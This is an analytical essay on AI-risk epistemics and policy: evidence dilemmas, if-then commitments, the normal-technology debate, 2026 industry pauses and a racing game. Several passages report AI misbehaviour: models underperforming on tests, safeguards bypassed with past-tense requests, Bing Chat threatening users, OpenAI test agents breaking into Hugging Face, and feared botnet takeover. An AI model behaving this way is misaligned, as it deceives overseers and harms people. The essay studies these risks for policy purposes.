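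In *What's important in AI for epistemics*, Lukas Finnveden is especially concerned with the reasoning of whoever first develops AI powerful enough to transform the world. These developers will make important decisions and have the best models for building reasoning tools, so he wants them to see the potential of such tools as soon as possible. Better tools would help if the main danger is that well-meaning developers make a mistake, but they could also make developers who want to seize power more effective at it.

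### Seeing a danger and stopping for it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives knowledge a more limited role in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), which considers how to avoid losing control of AI. Like Muehlhauser, he separates the difficulty of the problem from society's competence. Nobody can choose the difficulty, because it depends on technical facts such as which training methods make AI systems deceptive. Competence determines which versions of the problem society would survive.

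One can calculate the total chance of avoiding disaster by multiplying the chance of facing each possible version of the problem by the chance of handling it, then adding the results. The aim is then to raise competence where it adds most to the total, even if the hardest versions remain out of reach. Gradual improvement is therefore worthwhile, which pessimists often doubt.

Carlsmith thinks competence depends mainly on three abilities. Safety progress lets developers build more powerful AI safely. Risk evaluation lets them judge how powerful their systems are, how much power they can handle safely, and where their next step would take them. Capability restraint lets them stop before they build AI too powerful for them to handle safely.

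He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave in which patches of slime release poison gas when anyone touches them. The explorers' heat lamp, which melts the slime safely, stands for safety progress. Their flashlight stands for risk evaluation, and their willingness to wait until they have cleared the way stands for restraint.

Better risk evaluation protects only developers who are willing to stop. If several are racing, a careful one may see a danger and wait while a reckless one goes ahead. But restraint also requires giving up much more when risk evaluation is poor, because developers who can't identify the dangers must stop altogether to avoid them. This is one way to understand why MIRI wants a halt. With better risk evaluation, developers might need to avoid only some kinds of AI, or to pause only at certain points.

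Carlsmith counts the general quality of public discussion and forecasting as part of "backdrop capacity", a broader category that also includes wealth, health and trustworthy institutions. He thinks this capacity affects all three abilities, often indirectly. He also doubts that AI tools alone would do much to bring about a global pause if the main obstacle is political will. On his account, society needs to see the danger, but seeing it clearly might not be enough to prevent it.

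### AI improves fastest where feedback is cheap

Much of Forethought's hope depends on AI becoming good at judgement, but one reader of its 2026 article replied that AI is improving at the wrong things. AI systems already think faster than people and know more than any individual, yet the reader still couldn't give a model a paper from an unfamiliar field and trust it to judge whether the conclusions were reasonable.

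The likely reason is how developers train these systems. A model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker scores each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program, but nobody has a comparable checker for philosophy or long-term strategy. Developers also get quick feedback on persuasion, because they can soon see whether people like an answer or change their minds. AI might therefore learn to convince people before it learns to be right, the opposite of the order Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want.

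Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a similar argument that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. He thinks AI systems mostly get good at what they can practise. The internet supplies actual code for programming, but only descriptions and advice for most other tasks. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He doesn't think simulated practice would solve the problem, because the AI systems doing the research couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test.

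If Reed is right, AI will be slower to give good strategic advice, but the compressed century will also be less likely, so society will have more time to manage without that advice. The worst case is in between, where AI is good enough at hacking and persuasion to do great harm but its judgement is too poor to help anyone prevent it.

Some supporters of reasoning tools answer that the gap will close. Another reader expects models to get better at noticing their own mistakes, since developers are trying several ways to improve this. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* adds that the technical work looks very doable and that people may dismiss AI's strategic thinking because they overrate their own. Some people may overrate their own thinking, but that gives no reason to trust the AI's judgement.

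Developers could also create the missing feedback. The datasets and tests that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend would help, and forecasting is a natural way to score judgement because events eventually show who was right. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training a model on information up to 2015, asking it about 2016 and then moving on to the next year, though they admit that this might be difficult and ineffective. A good record on such questions would justify some trust, but it might not carry over to the questions that matter most here, such as whether a new kind of treaty will hold, because history contains few similar cases.

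The most convincing answer is that much of collective reasoning is tedious work that needs little judgement, such as tracing a claim to its source, checking whether the source supports it, and finding the best evidence on the other side. AI can do far more of this than people have time for, and users can check the results. AI tools could therefore shorten the noticing and interpreting stages even if AI remains a poor strategist. But the reader who made this point thinks checking claims may be the smaller part of the problem. People who feel threatened often care more about loyalty to their side than about accuracy, and they may not want to use the tools at all.

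## The view that evidence about AI risk arrives too late

Tools for checking claims can only work with evidence that exists, and there isn't much yet on some of the dangers from AI. AI systems change within months, while finding out how they affect the world can take years.

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to help governments with the evidence dilemma that results. Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work or even do harm, and may then be stuck with them, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people unprotected.

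Governments asked for this series of reports at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series and led a team of over 30 writers for the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated an adviser, but the writers decided what to include. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't tell governments how to resolve the dilemma it describes. The dilemma also affects the report itself, which came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

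In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston argued that a new technology is easy to change while nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended developing technologies in small steps and keeping them flexible, so that people could learn from mistakes quickly and cheaply. Some of the feared AI disasters would pose a worse problem than Collingridge's dilemma, because society couldn't correct them later at all.

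### Why the evidence is slow

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but Bengio and colleagues find that these tests poorly predict what happens in real use. A high score may overstate what a model can do, because many tests use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer by taking shortcuts. In experiments, researchers have also observed models doing worse on a test than they would elsewhere.

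Testers can't try everything either. Researchers have got around safeguards just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. And for some dangers, a realistic test would itself be dangerous, because it could mean doing part of the work of making a weapon, for example.

Even good tests help outsiders only if developers share the results. Developers often keep other important facts secret too, such as what data they used to train a model. They may have good reasons, such as protecting their models from attackers. But filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, and an outside expert would want to know whether the developer did this.

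Outsiders can't easily repeat AI companies' work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also have internal models more capable than any they offer the public. The most dangerous system at a given time may therefore be one that few outsiders have examined.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example of the harm secrecy does. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. It couldn't directly hurt anyone, and Microsoft patched the problem, but the company never published a report on the decisions that had led to it. This warning sign was public, but outside researchers lacked the information to interpret it properly.

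Other effects appear only once many people use a system. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The models still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones.

A long period without accidents can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Those successes were part of the reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

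The delay is much worse for some dangers than for others. AI-generated media already causes harm that researchers can study, and Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust. For dangers from future AI, researchers have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Someone who won't accept that kind of evidence is in effect waiting for the harm to happen.

### When it makes sense to wait

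A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the choice between acting now and waiting. Suppose that acting now means spending *c* and averts the harm. The danger is real with probability *p*, and if it's real and nobody averts the harm, society loses *H*. If society waits, evidence comes in time with probability *q*, and society then spends *c* to avert the harm.

Acting now costs *c* whether or not the danger is real. The expected cost of waiting is:

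*p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*H*]

If *c* is 1, *H* is 100, *p* is 0.1 and evidence has a 50% chance of coming in time (*q* = 0.5), the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (0.5 + 50), or 5.05, about five times the loss from acting. Waiting is better only if *q* exceeds (*H* − *c*/*p*)/(*H* − *c*), or about 0.91. If *p* is 0.02, waiting is better once *q* exceeds about 0.51. If *p* is below 0.01, waiting is better even if the evidence is certain to come too late.

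So two people can agree about the size of the harm and the cost of preventing it, and still reasonably disagree about waiting. Someone who thinks the danger has a 2% chance of being real can justify waiting if evidence is only slightly more likely than not to come in time, while someone who puts the chance at 10% needs to be 91% sure that it will.

An epistemic capacity is an ability, such as forecasting or independent testing, that shortens the response lag by improving knowledge, which raises *q* in this model. But evidence comes "in time" only if society can still interpret it, agree, decide and carry out a measure before the window closes. A government that drafts and enforces rules faster therefore also raises *q*, even if it learns nothing sooner.

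Better evidence (a higher *q*) is most valuable when a government refuses to act without proof. If *p* is 0.1 and the government waits for proof, every ten percentage points added to *q* save it 0.99, almost the full cost of acting. If the government is willing to act early, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 saves it nothing, because acting early is still cheaper than waiting.

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of AGI risk isn't meaningful, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but a government that refuses to estimate *p* still has to act or wait. With the costs above and *q* at 0.5, waiting has the lower expected cost only if *p* is below about 2%, so a government that waits is acting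 as if it believed *p* is that low. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the values of *H* and *q* are also guesses. They are, so the model is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling who is right.

It also leaves out several things that matter:

- Early action may fail. If acting without good evidence averts the harm only half the time, its expected cost at a *p* of 0.1 is 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 6. Waiting, at 5.05, is then cheaper, provided that action based on better evidence always works.
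- Bad rules can become entrenched. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when they answer questions, which these rules may miss. A government that can't easily change such a rule pays more than *c*.
- Acting may become more expensive. The model charges *c* now or later, but Collingridge would expect the price to rise as people come to depend on the technology.
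- Evidence can be wrong. A false alarm could make society pay for a measure it didn't need.

A government can also usually start with a step that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, then decide on a more burdensome one later. Much of the dispute is about which steps impose little enough burden to take now.

### How much evidence to demand

This dispute became heated in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed it, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The publication Transformer wrote that many people calling for "evidence-based policy" doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic and were implying that policy should ignore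 such risks until more is known.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, took a more moderate position. They wanted the risks behind a policy to meet a "high evidentiary standard" before a government commits heavily to it, because a law based on a poor understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. But they didn't want governments to do nothing, and they also asked for more openness from developers and a way to detect dangerous abilities early.

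Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. For instance, developers can fairly easily train a model not to say openly hostile things about a group of people, but subtler prejudices remain in how it describes them. The companies that regulation would affect also conduct and fund much of the research. A government that considers only existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect some dangers, even if every researcher is honest.

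Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 proposal didn't disclose in it that they had ties to AI companies or other firms.

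Those ties should have been disclosed, but they don't make the proposal wrong. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because the tobacco industry cast doubt on harms researchers had already documented, whereas nobody has documented a mass-casualty disaster caused by AI. The argument about biased evidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Casper and colleagues propose to resolve much of the dispute by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as when food law bans an ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as when food law requires a nutrition label. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation imposes little burden and improves understanding.

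Bommasani and a larger group of colleagues moved closer to this view in a 2025 *Science* article. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to delay regulation, and this time they listed their own ties to companies. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more, and protect independent researchers. Researchers need this protection because bypassing a model's safeguards to study it usually breaks the developer's terms of service and can get them banned or sued. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, which discusses the article, adds that governments could help scientists reach consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

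Both groups now agree that policy should produce evidence. It is harder to agree on what counts as evidence. The *Science* article points out that health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. The risk of an unprecedented AI disaster could hardly ever justify action in advance under the standards of health policy, whereas a good forecast might be enough under those of economic policy.

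Bommasani and his colleagues also want policy to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. This is sensible for existing models, since there's little point in restricting a model for repeating what anyone can find online. The investor Martin Casado goes further and would keep to existing regulation until the marginal risks are understood. But nobody can measure the marginal risk of a model that hasn't been built, so his rule would prevent special preparation for future dangers.

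Some measures are worthwhile even if *p* turns out to be tiny. For example, the *Science* article recommends strengthening defences that are already too weak without AI, such as computer security.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, explains how developers or regulators can turn such agreement into commitments. They name a tripwire, which is an ability that would make an AI model dangerous, and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay releasing the model or even stop developing it.

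For example, the tripwire could be a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer would then have to make sure that determined users couldn't get this help and that terrorists couldn't steal the model. This commitment protects someone who expects such a model soon, while someone who thinks it will never exist expects to pay for little more than some tests.

If-then commitments let people do some of the agreeing and deciding before a warning sign appears. This shortens the delay afterwards, so evidence that would have come too late may become useful. Such commitments seem to have prompted several developers to add safeguards to new models in 2025 without waiting for proof.

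The main weakness is that it's hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. In the ideal experiment, determined novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could responsibly run it. Researchers could have them work with a harmless microbe instead, but this is slow and expensive. So most tests give the model an easier task, such as answering biology questions. A model that does badly probably can't replace an expert, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

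A weak result may also understate what a model can do, because the model might do better with different prompts or additional tools. Developers can allow for this by acting when a model comes close to the tripwire, though this buffer will sometimes hold back a harmless model.

Commitments also differ greatly in what they require. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's framework called for stopping development at its highest level of risk, while Nvidia's called for a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, which could be the company's own ethics committee. Most commitments are voluntary, and there are no standard outside audits. Several developers revised theirs in 2025 to cover additional dangers, but a company can also weaken a voluntary commitment.

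*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers a promise someone could have made in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share their developers' aims. It argues that models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should now pause as if they had made the promise. It's easy to choose tripwires in hindsight, and people may have learned since 2020 that this behaviour is less dangerous in today's models than they would have expected. But they may also have got used to it. A company with a written commitment at least has to explain why it no longer considers a tripwire alarming.

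### Rules whose purpose is to produce evidence

An if-then commitment works only if someone notices that its condition has been met. Casper and colleagues therefore list fifteen goals for rules that would bring in more information, whatever the danger turns out to be. For example, governments could require developers to register their most powerful models, have independent experts assess them, report on their risks and describe how to shut them down. By Casper and colleagues' count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen goals and the United Kingdom only one, a government institute that studies AI risks. California has since required developers to disclose their safety frameworks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also treats gaps in the evidence as a reason to be more open, give outside researchers access to models and report harmful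 incidents.

Companies have a reason not to collect information about AI risks unless they must. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help someone sue them. If every developer has to document its risks, a careful developer is no longer at a disadvantage for doing so. Courts could also compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors.

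Developers may complain about the paperwork, but the largest have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. They may also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence is supposed to affect policy. Because the burden is light, crude rules are also more acceptable. A threshold based on computing power is a poor way to decide which models to ban, but if it only determines which developers must register, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

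But these rules can't fully remove the dilemma. Developers can fill in forms without revealing much, and a government needs skilled staff to notice. Reports based on poor tests are poor evidence. The rules also take time to pass, and politicians can use them as an excuse to keep collecting information when they should be acting on it.

Under a stricter approach, a lack of evidence would delay the developer's release instead of the government's response. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions risk management frameworks that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a new model. A developer would then want good evidence as soon as possible, since it couldn't sell the model without it. But Bengio and colleagues find that nobody can yet give strong numerical assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A government that demanded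 such assurance would in effect ban new models, while one that accepted much less might let developers qualify with the same unreliable tests they use now.

Evidence that comes in time may still change little. Bengio and colleagues note that competition gives companies and countries reasons to neglect safety even when the evidence is available.

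## The opposing views: there is enough time, or incentives decide

The pessimists, Forethought, and the people who fear that evidence will come too late all assume that time is short and that better knowledge would change what society does. Some critics reject the first assumption and think society has decades to adjust to AI. Others reject the second and think companies and governments already understand the danger fairly well but carry on because of competition.

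### Why inventions take decades to change the world

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), made the best-known case that there is enough time. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it.

Their argument separates stages of AI progress that people often conflate. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, some people adopt the products early, and eventually everyone else adapts their work, habits and rules. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming as an example. The large language model was the invention, the AI code editor was the product, and people who make simple apps with such an editor are early adopters. In the last stage he expects "extreme personalization", presumably software tailored to each user.

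Charts of AI capability mostly show the first stage, and later stages can be much slower. When factories adopted electricity, for example, owners who replaced a steam engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

A good test score is also weak evidence that a product will work. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a system that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such gaps to be widest where mistakes do the most harm. In medicine and other safety-critical work, they think adoption will lag decades behind what AI can do, because organisations change slowly and regulators demand caution.

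In 2026 they examined one cause of the gap. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, they and their colleagues propose that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Two systems that each get 90% of cases right can need very different amounts of checking. If one always fails on the same recognisable kind of case, a person can handle those cases and leave the rest to the machine. If the other fails at random, someone has to check everything. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100).

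Narayanan and Kapoor don't want people to judge their thesis, that AI is a normal technology, by the latest product. Many readers came round to their view after GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (4o4-ai), Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one release could change their minds about where AI is heading. An impressive release shouldn't change anyone's mind so easily either. They planned to finish a book on the thesis in late 2026.

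If they're right, the response window for many dangers is much longer than it looks. Suppose a company turns an invention into a product after one year, and hospitals take another six years to depend on it. A society that takes 34 months to respond would be far too slow if the harm came with the invention, but would have about four years to spare if the harm came only once hospitals depended on the product. Slow adoption also produces evidence, because most hospitals can watch what happens to the first few.

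Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to prepare. They think reducing uncertainty should be a top goal of policy, which would mean funding research on AI's risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. They recommend guarding against catastrophes through resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because they think such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting AI to a few companies would give those companies a lot of power. They don't oppose regulation in general. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

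So they agree with Forethought that society should learn more about AI, but disagree about how urgent this is and what governments should do in the meantime.

### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but says it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. The length of the response window depends mostly on whether a particular danger can arise before most people have adopted the technology, as some can, and hardly at all on whether AI counts as "normal".

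One such danger comes from the AI companies' own use of AI. These companies have none of a hospital's reasons to adopt AI slowly. They understand the tools, they can quickly test whether a program works, and they don't need a regulator's approval to use it. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems. If AI starts an intelligence explosion, it will do so inside companies like Anthropic, however slowly hospitals and courts adapt.

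A model may be dangerous before it becomes a product. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Criminals can also adopt AI quickly, since they lose little when an attack fails and don't need anyone's permission.

*AI as Normal Technology* can make it easy to forget that a society slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to regulate it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Slow regulation is harmless for dangers that arise through adoption, because they develop slowly too, but it is much worse for a danger that arises in a laboratory.

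Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably answer that the Hugging Face attack, which did little economic damage and hurt nobody, came partly from bad security, an ordinary problem that companies know many ways to reduce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project and expects AI to become dangerous soon, blamed the attack partly on OpenAI's "very bad security" and sloppy training, though he added that other companies weren't much better. But Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works only while attacks stay small enough to learn from.

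Their argument is convincing for AI's effects on most jobs, medicine and the courts. For loss of control and some kinds of misuse, it holds only if AI doesn't become very dangerous before it is widely adopted. We can't judge whether that's true from the history of electricity, because it depends much more on how fast AI itself improves.

### Going ahead despite the danger

On the incentive view, more time wouldn't help much, because companies and governments would spend it racing.

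Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain by ignorance of the risks. In a January 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz noted that he also called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in the essay. The next month, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

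The pledge was already under pressure. A profile of Amodei on Readwise says that in early 2025 the company was hurrying to release a model because competitors were about to release theirs, while he was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $60 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone proves little, but Amodei had been saying much the same for years without being legally required to.

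A *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, found a similar pattern at OpenAI. According to the article, two employees emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no further security measures followed. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

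Here somebody noticed the warning sign and told the people in charge, so better reporting wouldn't have been enough. It's less clear whether the executives believed the warning. They may have understood the risk and accepted it to meet a deadline, or they may have thought the employees were exaggerating. Competition could also cause that mistaken belief, since it's convenient to think a warning is exaggerated when acting on it would delay a product. So in practice it may be hard to separate bad incentives from bad beliefs.

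President Trump's conduct can be read in the same two ways. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI* (2026) reports that when he made the vow on 29 September, he also described AI as a race with China in which there would be no second place, and that he saw little reason to cooperate because America was ahead. This sounds like the incentive view. But he also said that America was leading "by a lot", and a leader who feared the technology could use a big lead to slow down with little risk of losing it. His conduct seems to come at least partly from not believing that AI is very dangerous, which would be a failure at the agreeing stage.

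China's official press didn't welcome a slowdown either. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) quotes the state newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal to slow down an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A rival that would lose by heeding a warning can see it as a trick, even if the warning is sincere.

On the day Trump promised not to stifle AI, he also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It asks each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump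 called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

The accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) points out, so each company can choose who examines it and how. It also includes no call to slow down. Governments and companies that know about a danger but don't want to lose a race would probably sign a very similar accord. Still, Amodei called it "a start", and outside audits could produce useful evidence. The text also leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

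### The pauses of 2026

Other events of 2026 are harder to explain if competition always outweighs caution. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and held back its largest planned run until the end of August. Anthropic announced in the same month that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI then began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the first pause was short. But according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Rugaber, 2026), the company said later that month that it would pause training its latest model, as reports of rogue agents multiplied. It also halted the release of another model. Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model" and postponed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident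 safety decisions".

Employees of AI companies also published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) linked to it and adopted its phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two things had convinced him the industry must slow down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He worried this could be possible within 6 to 12 months.

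In his view a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. With today's models, he thought, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
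2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI soon matched it. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, agreed with Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026) reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but wouldn't do much about dangers that arise inside the companies.

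The new evidence probably explains much of this change, since competition between the companies hadn't eased over the summer. Commercial interest could also explain it, because a company whose agents break into other companies may face lawsuits, angry customers and nervous investors. Knowledge matters in both explanations, as customers and investors can react only to an incident they hear about.

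In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further in November. He still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it got better at detecting misuse. He said no incident had forced the training delay.

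He also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes later models more capable. The law he wants would set the period at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

The gap between these two numbers roughly shows how much competition matters. His knowledge of the danger is the same in both cases, but he would make everyone wait four to six times as long as his company now waits alone. The comparison is imperfect because he calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, and he may have other reasons to start small. Still, it fits the view that he understands the danger and that competition limits what he does about it.

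Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even the direction of Amodei's plan inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver has to stop. He first described the plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14 days he thought 85 was more accurate.

Anthropic's rivals didn't obviously slow down with it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports Amodei's defence that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the stock market didn't punish Anthropic for waiting. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that its shares rose by about 8% in early trading. Investors may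 have welcomed the caution or judged that it would cost very little.

The companies that promised outside evaluators have so far only partly kept that promise. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writes that evaluators haven't been given the full access of an employee, because the developers have trade secrets to protect.

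### How beliefs can change a race

People who stress epistemics can reply that incentives depend on beliefs. A company races because it thinks racing is in its interest, and that judgment depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is and what it expects its rivals to do.

A simple game with invented payoffs makes this precise. Two companies each choose to pause or race. Each company that races lowers both companies' payoffs by *d*, which represents the added risk of a disaster that would hurt both. The table gives the first company's payoffs, and the game is the same for the second.

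| | The second company pauses | The second company races |
|---|---|---|
| **The first company pauses** | 3 | −*d* |
| **The first company races** | 4 − *d* | 2 − 2*d* |

If the second company pauses, the first gets 3 by pausing and 4 − *d* by racing, so it does better to pause if *d* is above 1. If the second company races, the first gets −*d* by pausing and 2 − 2*d* by racing, so it does better to pause only if *d* is above 2. There are therefore three cases:

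- If *d* is below 1, each company does best to race whatever the other does. Both race, although both would be better off if both paused. This is the game that people who hold the incentive view usually have in mind.
- If *d* is between 1 and 2, each company prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If *d* is above 2, each company does best to pause whatever the other does.

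The companies don't know the true *d*, so they act on their estimates of it. If both believe it is 0.5 and then see evidence that it is 2.5, both will stop racing, even without a treaty or law.

In the middle case, a company also needs to know what its rival will do. Suppose it thinks the rival will pause with probability *r*. Pausing instead of racing gains it *d* − 1 if the rival pauses and *d* − 2 if the rival races. On average it gains:

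*r*(*d* − 1) + (1 − *r*)(*d* − 2) = *d* − 2 + *r*

So it should pause if *r* is greater than 2 − *d*. A company that believes *d* is 1.5 should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. If it believes *d* is 1.2, that threshold rises to 80%.

Common knowledge matters here. Suppose that both companies privately believe *d* is 1.5, but each thinks the other believes it is 0.5. Each expects the other to race, so both race and get −1, when they could have had 3. Teaching them more about the danger won't help, because they already agree about it. They need to find out that they agree, and each needs to be able to check that the other has really paused. Public statements like Amodei's and Altman's can help them find out that they agree, and embedded evaluators could help them check for a pause. The evaluators need proper access, because a company that wants its rivals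 to pause while it races would make the same public statements.

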